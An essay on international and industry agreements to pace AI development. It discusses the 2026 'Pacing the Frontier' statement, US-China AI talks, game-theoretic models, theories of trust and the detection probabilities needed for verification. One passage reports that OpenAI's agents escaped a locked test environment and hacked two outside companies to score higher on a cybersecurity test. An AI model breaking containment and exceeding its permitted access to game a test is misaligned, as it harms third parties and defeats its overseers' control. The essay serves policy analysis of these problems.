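# What agreements on AI require: verifiable claims or trust in shared goals

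## What AI companies and governments have agreed, and why they hesitate to go further

Agreements to limit artificial intelligence (AI) are commitments by companies or states to slow, restrict or report on their development of AI, usually on condition that others do the same. As in arms control, each party has to decide whether to believe that the others are keeping their commitments. This became a practical problem in 2026, when staff and heads of the leading AI companies called for a way to slow down together, and the United States and China began official talks on the risks of AI. The results so far are modest, mostly promises that only the party making them can check.

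### The call for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") AI models published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatories in an early count on its website, more than 1,200 within a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and more than 1,300 within a week. The signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and senior figures from Google DeepMind and Meta. A copy of the list made on the first day, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, so nearly a quarter withheld their names.

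The signatories worry about the automation of AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Their companies believe they could be close to it, and progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, so that industry and governments would have the option of buying time, but they do not ask for a slowdown now. They make no commitments themselves, so outsiders have nothing to check yet.

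According to the statement, competition puts each company and each country under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI put it more bluntly in a comment beside his signature, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In game theory, common knowledge is something everyone knows, everyone knows that the others know, and so on. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

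Companies do sometimes pause on their own. A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But an emergency pause to deal with a danger inside one company is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back for months while competitors carry on.

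On 12 September the four biggest AI companies went further and endorsed slower development, even if it meant somewhat less growth (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei had called for this in an open essay. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported mixed reactions from policymakers, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China had called the appeal a "Cold War tactic". The suspicion is understandable, whatever the companies' motives, because if everyone slows by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Rivals also have little evidence of whether the companies mean it, since they can see when a company releases a model but not how fast it is training the next one.

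### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched, since the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The present talks stem from President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the announcement by a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson.

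A promise to talk is among the easiest to check, because both parties take part in the talks. China and the United States kept their promise to discuss AI. They held their first dialogue in September, during a round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). But neither side can tell from such a meeting whether the other has changed anything at home.

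The incident channel is more ambitious. Around the time of the September talks, the American side proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, listed mistrust among the obstacles. The two governments nonetheless announced a channel on 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House named the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

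Much about the US-China incident channel remains unclear. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet did not define an "incident". The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In mid-November, the public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

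If the two governments settled all of this, each would be promising to warn the other of serious incidents involving its own AI. Either could check that the channel works by sending a message, but not that the other was reporting every incident. A month without alerts might mean that nothing happened, or that a government kept an incident quiet. It would have reasons to, since by sending an alert it would reveal to a rival that its systems had failed, and perhaps how. Some incidents would come out anyway. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, as in the OpenAI case, the victim may have records to compare with the official account. An incident that stays inside a laboratory or a military network leaves no such outside evidence, so each government would have to trust the other to report it.

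Further talks were due in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The exchange was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Here too, each side can study the methods it receives but cannot know what the other held back.

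Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides described the outcome differently. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer and mentions neither weapons nor a joint pledge. In it, Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Neither account quotes an agreed text or reports an exchange of testing methods.

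Even in Bessent's version, it is unclear how much the pledge covers. He spoke at first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a single drone's choice of target, while the second might cover little more than the order to start an operation. "Involved" is also vague, because an officer who spends two seconds approving a computer's recommendation is involved in some sense. If both governments agreed on a strict meaning, an attack that a human approved could still look the same to the country under attack as one that software launched alone. The difference lies in the attacker's command procedures, which armed forces do not normally show to their rivals.

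None of these instruments limits what either country may build, and that is partly deliberate. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and he rejected global regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, has warned against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance". In the interview where he praised the Shenzhen pledge, Bessent called the American companies' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Straits Times also quotes his more general caution that "our interests will not always coincide".

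### Two ways in which mistrust blocks cooperation

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of the companies' and governments' position. In both, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. Each cell in the tables below gives the value of the outcome to A, then its value to B. The numbers are invented for illustration.

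In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had slowed.

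A does better by racing, whatever it expects B to do. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1. Racing is worth 1 more at every value of *p*, so A would race even if it were certain that B would slow. Their mistrust is an accurate view of their incentives, and a sincere promise from B will not help unless the payoffs change.

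In the stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, but loses if it cooperates alone. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story about hunters who must work together to catch a stag, though any one of them can leave his post and catch a hare.

| Stag hunt | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to slow if B does, since 4 is more than 3, but fears slowing alone and getting 0. If *p* is the chance that B slows, slowing is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so A does better by slowing only if *p* is above two thirds. If A puts the chance at 60 per cent, A races. B may reason in the same way, and then both race although each wanted the joint slowdown more than any other outcome. Mistrust leads to a race here without any conflict of interest, and the race reinforces the mistrust,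 because each side sees the other racing and concludes that it was right to be wary.

Axios called the AI companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. Gao's remark that nobody will stop alone fits both that model and the stag hunt. Schulman's hope for common knowledge makes most sense in a stag hunt, where learning that others are willing can be enough to change one's choice. The endorsements of 12 September also sound like those of stag hunters, but they are weak evidence. In both tables, a developer that fully intends to race is better off if the other one slows (4 instead of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3 instead of 2 in the stag hunt), so it too has a reason to call for restraint.

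Which game the two governments are playing probably depends on the subject. A false alarm over an AI incident could hurt both countries, and neither gains much by causing one, so warnings look more like a stag hunt. The contest for the most capable models looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, at least as Bessent describes it. But a government that expects to win might prefer an open race to a joint slowdown, and it would then be playing neither game. Verification would not bring it into an agreement, because it would not want the agreement even if everyone kept it.

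### Monitoring and verification

When two parties want an agreement but don't trust each other, they usually check on each other. Monitoring is collecting information about what a party does, and verification is using that information to judge whether the party keeps the agreement. For example, a government might monitor another by photographing a new data centre from a satellite, then verify compliance by judging whether the data centre breaks an agreed limit. Verification therefore requires a rule as well as evidence. No such rule has been made public yet for the incident channel. Until someone defines an incident, even a government that could see everything in the other's laboratories could not say that the other had failed to report one. The Shenzhen pledge would be hard to verify even if the two sides agreed on a definition, because the evidence is inside each side's chain of command.

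Monitoring helps in both games, but in different ways. In the stag hunt, good evidence that B has slowed down can raise A's estimate above two thirds, and A then slows voluntarily. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would still prefer to race after seeing the same evidence, but the prospect of B detecting A's racing and responding can change A's choice. If B responds to any racing it detects by racing too, quickly enough that A ends up with 1 instead of 4, then cheating is worth 4 − 3*d* to A, where *d* is the chance of detection. This is less than the 3 A gets from honest slowing when *d* is above one third. Imperfect detection can therefore deter cheating, provided it comes early enough for B to respond in time.

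This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that rivals can make agreements without liking each other. On these numbers, A needs to believe only that B's conduct is visible and that B would not gain by cheating, not that B means well. But this conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the forbidden conduct leaves traces, that the parties interpret those traces in the same way, and that discovering a violation late is still useful. Can agreements on AI rest on verifiable claims, meaning statements about conduct that another party can test against evidence the claimant does not fully control? Or must the parties also trust that they want the same things?

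## Trust in another's goals and assurance about its conduct

People who say that the United States and China do not trust each other may mean that each dislikes what the other wants, or only that neither can be sure what the other will do. Trust in another's goals is the belief that another party will act well because it wants what you want or cares about your interests. Assurance is the belief that it will comply because it has incentives to, whatever its goals. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi introduced this sense of the term. Inspections can provide assurance fairly directly, but they reveal much less about what a party wants.

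### Trusting someone to do something

Trust usually concerns a particular matter. Russell Hardin, a political theorist, described it as a relation with three parts: A trusts B to do X. Cook, in *Trust in Society*, gives the example of a friend you trust to look after your money, your post and your cat while you are on holiday, but not your car or your child. Whether the United States and China "trust each other" has no single answer, because the American government might trust China to answer a message on the new incident channel but not to report every incident.

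According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting someone to do something requires relying on them to be both competent and willing to do it. It also requires accepting some risk, because there would be no need to trust them if there were a guarantee that they would do it.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier preferred a slightly different formula, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. B has some discretion over how to look after C, within limits B is supposed to understand. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has betrayed the parents' trust, even if she meant well. Hardin's version suits a treaty that lists permitted and forbidden acts, since an inspector can check each one. A vaguer promise, such as Xi's call to keep AI under human control, fits Baier's formula better because it leaves each government to decide what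 the promise involves.

Karen Jones, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, argues that both formulas miss a more basic kind of trust, which terrorism often undermines. A person who has lost it may feel unsafe without suspecting anyone of anything in particular. Something similar may affect rival states, since no treaty can list every hostile act.

### Goodwill, interest and incentives

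A may have any of several reasons for expecting B to do X, and theorists disagree about which count as trust. For Baier, the reason has to be B's goodwill. People also rely on one another's habits, fears and greed, but when that kind of reliance fails they are merely disappointed. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, but they would have had no right to feel betrayed if he had slept in. The two kinds of reliance often occur together. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust the shopkeeper to want customers to stay healthy.

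In the lectures *Trust*, Baier (1991) gave an example close to arms control, in which a wife counts on her husband's fidelity because she controls the money and has reliable spies. She may predict his behavior very well, since he does not dare to stray, but she does not trust him. Baier called trust an alternative to vigilance and the threat of sanctions. On this view, a treaty with perfect inspections and severe penalties would leave no need for trust.

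Other philosophers think trust allows some vigilance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that one party can monitor another it trusts up to some threshold, beyond which more monitoring means less trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* leaves open whether such a threshold exists. A government might well inspect an ally it trusts, for instance because its own parliament insists on evidence.

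Making goodwill the test of trust also faces objections. People trust strangers for directions without supposing that the strangers care about them. A confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill, but it would be odd to say that the trickster trusts the victim. Jones gave up her own goodwill theory partly because she could not find a suitable definition of goodwill. Defining it as friendly feeling is too narrow to cover all trust, while counting any positive motive as goodwill explains very little.

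Hardin avoided the problem by starting from self-interest. In his account, B takes A's interests seriously because B wants the relationship to continue. He called this "encapsulated interest", since A's interests become part of B's own. For example, a chip manufacturer might keep a customer's designs secret because it wants next year's order. Cook notes that B may also encapsulate A's interests out of affection, as a mother does, so the account covers intimate relationships as well as commercial ones.

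Critics reply that Hardin has described reliability rather than trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual fantasies. He values the relationship and serves most of their interests, but they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why. The commercial version of encapsulated interest is mostly assurance by the definition above, because B complies only while it benefits from the relationship and may stop when the relationship is no longer worth keeping. This is awkward for AI agreements if one side expects to pull so far ahead that it will no longer need the other.

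Yamagishi distinguished trust from assurance more sharply. He argued that people have assurance, and do not need trust, when a partner has too little to gain from cheating. They need trust when the partner could profit at their expense. Cook summarises his evidence that people who think most others are honest are better than less trusting people at telling which partners will cheat. Less trusting people tend to avoid the risk. Yamagishi speculated that distrustful societies therefore do business in closed circles and miss opportunities with outsiders.

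The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann was concerned more with what trust does for A than with B's motives. *Trust and Power* (Luhmann, 2017), a translation of work first published in 1968 and 1975, starts from the premise that the future contains more possibilities than anyone can plan for. Anyone who tried to rule out every danger would never act. Trust lets people act by allowing them to ignore some of the possibilities. Similarly, a government considering an AI treaty could investigate hidden data centres, secret chip purchases and foreign subsidiaries for years without running out of things to check, but at some point it has to sign or refuse.

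Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, also distinguished trust from confidence. People who leave home unarmed every morning without considering the alternative have confidence, whereas parents who hire a babysitter show trust, because they have made a choice they might regret. He added that trust is only necessary when the possible damage is greater than the advantage sought, because otherwise the choice is ordinary calculation.

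Luhmann thought that modern life depends heavily on confidence in systems. People accept money from strangers because they have confidence in money, whatever they think of the strangers. Similarly, a government that accepts readings from a sensor in a rival's data centre relies on the sensor, the engineers who designed it and the procedures for protecting it. Morgner (2013), in *Trust and Confidence*, describes trust in persons as more binding but more easily broken, and trust in systems as less intense but more stable. Luhmann also warned of a vicious circle in which people who lose confidence in a system become less willing to trust their partners, which damages the system further. If a government caught its rival tampering with a sensor, it would probably doubt both the rival and the other sensors.

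Most of these writers had individuals in mind, but the political scientist Aaron Hoffman adapted the idea to states in his 2002 article *A Conceptualization of Trust in International Relations*. In his account, a state trusts another when it is willing to put its interests under the other's control because it believes the other will not use its discretion to do harm. The amount of discretion states give each other is therefore evidence of trust. Brian Rathbun's 2012 book *Trust in International Cooperation* distinguished strategic trust from generalised trust. Strategic trust is a judgement that a particular state has an interest in cooperating on a particular matter, which makes it close to assurance. Generalised trust is a disposition to think that others are mostly honest. Rathbun used generalised trust to explain why American politicians who faced the same foreign governments disagreed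 about joining international organisations.

None of these accounts requires A and B to want all the same things. Some philosophers argue that trust involves an expectation of shared values, norms or interests, but Baier requires only goodwill, and a person can wish you well while disagreeing with you about almost everything. Hardin's account requires a common interest in the relationship. Hoffman's requires A to believe that B will restrain itself, but leaves B's reasons fairly open. Luhmann's trust and Yamagishi's assurance require no shared goals. So "trust in shared goals", taken literally, demands more than most theorists of trust would. More realistically, rivals may need some belief about each other's goals on a few specific matters.

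### Enemies, friends and deposits

Two hostile nuclear powers can share the goal of avoiding an accidental war. Each expects the other to keep its warning systems in order, since a false alarm could destroy them both. Baier allowed that enemies can trust each other not to fire on a white flag, but she would probably not call this expectation trust, because each state is relying on the other's fear for itself. Hardin's account of trust does not fit well either, since neither state is protecting the other to preserve their relationship, and each might be glad if the other vanished. Assurance fits best, because an accident would harm the careless state with or without a treaty.

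The example is hard because B's fear of an accidental war is both a goal it shares with A and an incentive to be careful. Suppose B builds a missile defence good enough for it to survive the war. B then has less incentive to be careful, and A has to ask whether B also cares about A's survival. The shared fear also doesn't ensure openness, because a state may sincerely want no accidents and still prefer to conceal the ones it has had, as with AI incidents.

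A friend who means well but is incompetent presents the opposite problem. Baier retells a John Updike story in which a father standing in a swimming pool persuades his three-year-old son, Harold, to jump into his arms. Harold jumps, his father misses him, and the boy comes up coughing. Harold continues to trust his father as he grows up, which Baier thought reasonable, because the father had meant well and incompetence is easier to remedy than ill will. But nobody would advise Harold to jump again straight away.

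AI companies can fail in the same way. OpenAI presumably wanted its agents to stay inside their test environment, but they broke out and hacked two other companies. Trusting OpenAI's goals would not have protected anyone. A fine might have made OpenAI more careful, but it could not have given the company knowledge it lacked. Testing helps against incompetence, so verification is useful even between friends who don't suspect each other of anything. An inspector checking for incompetence would try to breach the security of declared computers, rather than search for undeclared ones as they would if they suspected deception.

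A rival with no goodwill can still make a commitment credible by handing over something valuable, such as a deposit. Writers on trust sometimes call this "hostage posting". Suppose B gives a sum *D* to a neutral bank and loses it if an inspector catches B training a forbidden model. Let *g* be B's gain from cheating and *d* the chance of detection. If B keeps the gain even when caught, cheating loses money on average when *d* × *D* is greater than *g*. With a gain of $1 billion and an even chance of detection, the deposit has to be more than $2 billion.

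This is about as pure a case of assurance as one can find, but A still needs some beliefs about B's goals. The deposit deters B only if B values the money more than whatever it could win by cheating. A company that mostly wants profit might be easy to deter. A government that thought a more capable model would decide a war might give up any sum, and A could not set *D* without knowing how B saw the future. The phrase "whatever its goals" in the definition of assurance therefore needs some caution, because even assurance that does not depend on goodwill requires a rough idea of what the other side wants and fears.

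The deposit also makes both sides rely on new parties. They need a bank that will not hand the money to the wrong government and an inspector who can recognise a forbidden model. B also needs protection against A inventing a violation to make B lose the money. In Luhmann's terms, the rivals have replaced some of their need to trust each other with a need for confidence in a system. This is often an improvement, since finding a reliable bank may be easier than reforming a rival.

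### Letting players cooperate without trust

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player makes a single choice, so a developer that slows down both helps its rival and risks being overtaken. If it races instead, the rival cannot tell whether it acted from greed or fear.

*Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship* (Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2005) reports a series of laboratory experiments in which players decided how far to expose themselves to a partner, and then separately whether to cooperate. The paper defines an act of trust as this voluntary exposure, which lets the partner do the player more good or more harm. Trust in this sense is an action that could come from a belief in the partner's goodwill or from a calculation about the partner's incentives, so "exposure" is a clearer term for it here.

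The best-known version uses coins, and each round goes as follows:

1. Each player receives ten coins.
2. Each player chooses how many of them to entrust to the partner, from none to ten, and the partner sees the number. (Some versions required at least one coin.)
3. Each player decides whether to return all the coins that the partner entrusted or keep them all. The experimenter doubles any coins that a player returns, but not coins that a player keeps.

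Let *n* be the number of coins that A entrusts to B, and *m* the number that B entrusts to A. A's earnings for the round are then:

| | B returns A's coins | B keeps A's coins |
|---|---|---|
| A returns B's coins | 10 + *n* | 10 − *n* |
| A keeps B's coins | 10 + *n* + *m* | 10 − *n* + *m* |

Whatever B does, A earns *m* more by keeping B's coins, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever both players entrust something. The players control how severe the dilemma is by choosing how many coins to entrust. If both entrust all ten coins and cooperate, each gets 20, while a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 30 and leaves the partner with nothing. If both entrust one coin, each gets 11 by cooperating, while a successful cheat gets 12 and the victim still has 9. A nervous player can start with one coin, return everything the partner sends, and learn how the partner behaves without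 risking much.

For comparison, a second group played a game in which a computer set the number of coins at random, from one to ten, and players chose only whether to return them. In both games, players spent the first 24 or 25 rounds with changing partners and computer-set amounts. They then had the same partner for at least 35 more rounds, without knowing when the game would end. A third group chose how many coins to risk but met a new partner every round. The table shows how often players returned the coins.

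| Condition | American players | Japanese players |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner, computer sets the amounts | 58% | 66% |
| Same partner, players choose the amounts | 90% | 76% |
| New partner each round, players choose the amounts | 53% | 47% |

When players controlled their exposure, cooperation between lasting partners was 32 percentage points higher among Americans and 10 points higher among Japanese. The Japanese difference is less certain because it does not meet the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* < .08 rather than .05). The Americans also entrusted more coins per round, 8.92 on average against 7.35 for the Japanese. The team that ran the American study had predicted that Americans would benefit more, because earlier surveys had found them less averse to risk and more trusting of people in general.

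Yamagishi and colleagues concluded from the last row of the table that the benefit depends on a lasting relationship. That seems broadly right, but control over one's exposure may help a little even among strangers, since 53 and 47 per cent are somewhat higher than the 39 and 42 per cent recorded when partners changed and a computer set the amounts.

### Does cooperation produce trust?

When Japanese players in the coin game learned that they now had a permanent partner, their cooperation rose almost at once to around 80 per cent, but the number of coins they entrusted stayed low at first and caught up only after about six rounds. Among the 45 players who never cheated in the first twelve rounds with their partner, the average rose from 5.36 coins to 9.96, almost the maximum. Among the 53 who cheated at least once, it rose from 4.06 to only 5.89.

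Yamagishi and colleagues took this as evidence that cooperation leads to trust rather than the reverse. The most common strategy was to return the partner's coins every time but adjust how many coins one entrusted according to the partner's last move. The 25 players who did this earned 650.8 yen on average. Eleven others punished a cheating partner by both keeping coins and entrusting fewer, and they earned 477 yen. The researchers compared the successful strategy to GRIT, or Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, which the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 for the superpowers to calm the Cold War through small conciliatory steps. The comparison suggests that hostile parties should start with cooperation that puts little at risk and raise the stakes as the record improves.

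This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headline figures make it appear. The experimenters paired players according to how often they had cooperated in the earlier rounds, so cooperative players tended to get cooperative partners. Some of the growth in exposure and the difference in earnings may come from this matching rather than from the strategy. Cooperation also rose suddenly before the new partners had done anything to earn it, once cheating could spoil a long and profitable series of rounds. The process therefore seems to have begun with assurance, in the form of an incentive.

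An older version of the experiment suggests that general trust matters too. In that game, players raised or lowered the size of all their own payoffs, and the partner could not see which they had chosen. Weeks before, the researchers had sorted the players by whether they agreed that most people are honest and trustworthy. High trusters cooperated 82 per cent of the time when they controlled their exposure, against 45 per cent in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Low trusters did no better with that control, cooperating 49 per cent of the time against 53 per cent in the ordinary game. Their rate rose to 67 per cent by the last eight rounds, but low trusters in the ordinary game had reached 73 per cent by then. Cooperation may well produce trust, but control over exposure helped only the players who had more trust to begin with.

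Later versions removed the rounds and let players entrust money in steps as small as 5 yen, waiting for each sum to come back before sending the next. In one such experiment, players entrusted 99 per cent of their money and returned what they received 95 per cent of the time. Yamagishi and colleagues described this as assurance rather than trust, because nobody would give up a profitable partner for 5 yen. To test the explanation, they charged 35 players a fee of 5 yen for each transfer, which made small steps unprofitable. The players then sent larger sums less often, and the share of the money that came back fell from 93 to 87 per cent. Larger sums are more tempting to keep, so one would expect some increase in cheating if incentives explained much of the players' honesty.

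In another experiment, three of the seven players in each group were graduate students with experience of such games, whom the researchers encouraged to exploit the others for as much money as they could. Players in these groups still returned the money 81 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent in groups without the graduate students. Given their instructions, the students probably had little goodwill, but they evidently found that cooperating was profitable.

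This is encouraging for anyone who wants agreements between rivals, but it is also a reason to be careful with the word "trust". A player who hands over all ten coins may believe that the partner is kind, or may simply have noticed that the partner wants to keep playing. We can't tell which from the game. Announcing the final round in advance would be one way to find out, since a partner who cares only about future earnings would have no reason to return the coins in that round.

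The players were mostly students, and the stakes were tiny. In the Japanese coin game, each coin was worth 2 yen, so the worst betrayal cost a player 20 yen (less than 20 US cents), and the player received ten new coins in the next round. A developer that exposes itself to a rival may not be able to recover from a betrayal. Companies could begin by exchanging incident reports or slowing a single project, but they cannot start with a comparably small risk if one secret training run could give a rival a lasting lead.

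The players also learned in every round, for certain and at no cost, whether their partner had cooperated. Without that information, they could not have adjusted their exposure in response to their partner's conduct. A company that promised to train its models more slowly might break the promise for months before anyone noticed, while a partner that saw no sign of cheating might be increasing its own exposure.

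## The argument that checking is enough

Rival AI developers don't have the coin game's automatic feedback, so they would have to check on each other. Some people who work on AI agreements think that good checks would make trust in the other side's goals unnecessary. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* says that missile inspections meant the Americans and Russians "were able to keep a treaty in the absence of trust", and that rivals could similarly inspect data centres. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* makes a similar case, although Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware and so has an interest in the answer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit AI training, and it makes verification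 central because the parties do not trust each other.

### Verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "verifiable claims" to AI governance. By then more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but outsiders had little way to tell whether anyone followed them. Brundage and colleagues compared this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the laws, technologies and institutions that keep aircraft safe, rather than because of its publicity about safety.

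"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood can be judged from evidence and arguments. A company's promise to follow its published rules on data use could qualify, since an auditor can compare the rules with the company's records. A promise to act in society's interests is too vague to check this way. Rivals also need evidence that the company does not fully control, because a company that breaks its promise might also falsify its records.

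Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to be able to tell whether their competitors were following best practices or cutting corners. Developers who cannot tell may cut corners themselves for fear of falling behind. But Brundage and colleagues did not think checking was enough. They wrote that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards organisations would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. Rival states have no such authority above them and generally enforce arms control by reciprocity, meaning a state that builds a banned weapon can expect others to build it too.

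### Five premises

The argument that checking is enough has five premises:

1. Each party prefers mutual restraint to an unrestrained race, whatever else it wants.
2. Each party can see the other's breaches in time.
3. Checking reveals little enough for both parties to accept it.
4. A detected breach brings a response that makes cheating unprofitable.
5. The parties can keep the rules apt as technology changes.

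If all five are true, rivals can make and keep an agreement without trusting each other's goals. Two governments that prefer restraint have a reason to sign, and they can let inspectors in if the inspectors learn little of use to a rival. After signing, a government that considers cheating will decide it is not worthwhile, because it expects the other to notice and respond. This reasoning continues to apply as long as the rules keep up with the technology.

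The first premise is nevertheless about what the parties want. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to ask when a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would be in a state's own interest. Two states each decide whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would harm both. If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause without needing assurance about the other. If they care much more about winning, both race. Between these extremes, they may be in a stag hunt, or the leader may pause while the weaker state races in the hope of overtaking it.

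Checking cannot help if a state prefers an open race to a joint pause, but technical work on verification often assumes that states are willing to sign. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends checking compliance "rather than relying on goodwill", but assumes "substantial political will" for cooperation.

### How likely detection has to be

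The one-third threshold for detection in the earlier prisoner's dilemma is one case of a general formula. Suppose a party expects the other side to comply. Let *T* be what it gets from undetected cheating, *R* what it gets from compliance and *L* what it gets if the other side catches it. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth (1 − *d*)*T* + *dL* on average. Compliance pays if *R* is at least as much, which means that

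*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *L*).

The top of the fraction is the extra gain from cheating, and the bottom is how much a cheat would lose by being detected. With *T* = 6, *R* = 4 and *L* = 1, *d* has to be at least 2/5, or 0.4. A harsher response can make up for weaker detection. If *L* were −4 instead of 1, a 0.2 chance of detection would be enough. But with *L* at 1, a government that valued undetected cheating at 16 instead of 6 would comply only if *d* were at least 0.8.

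Inspectors can reach the 0.4 threshold even if each inspection is unlikely to find a violation. Suppose each has a 0.1 chance of finding one. The chance that five independent inspections all miss it is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 0.41. This is just above the threshold, but all five inspections must take place before the cheater benefits.

But independence is a strong assumption. If all five inspections rely on a sensor that the cheat has learned to fool, they are no better than one. A cheat can also choose where to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore treats a whole system of checks as roughly as good as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of spotting forbidden training in a declared data centre but only a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre, a government that could build one in secret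 would face a *d* of about 0.1.

The same caution applies to random audits. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, if *n* random checks find no violations, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3/*n* of the items break the rules. Three hundred clean checks of a data centre's outputs would therefore put the share below 1 per cent at that confidence level, however large the data centre is. But this result covers only the outputs from which the auditors drew their sample, and a government that wanted to hide violations would probably commit them at another site.

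### Time, cost and credible threats

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives a similar threshold for two countries that agree to pause AI development. In its main example, a successful secret breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that attempts it, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 and an open race is worth 1.0. The required chance of detection is (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

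At that threshold, a country that tries a breakout anyway still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Monitoring at this level can deter a breakout but does not reliably stop one, so the other country is relying on its rival to make the same calculation with roughly the same values, and to act on the result. A cautious government might want to cut an attempt's chance of success to 10 per cent, but this would take about six times as much monitoring.

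Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. On Gan's figures, the most monitoring that either would pay for gives a detection chance of about 49 per cent over the first year. That is enough to deter a rival that calculates as Gan assumes, but not enough to make the countries 90 per cent safe from one that does not. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If inspections also exposed military or commercial secrets, the countries would accept even less monitoring.

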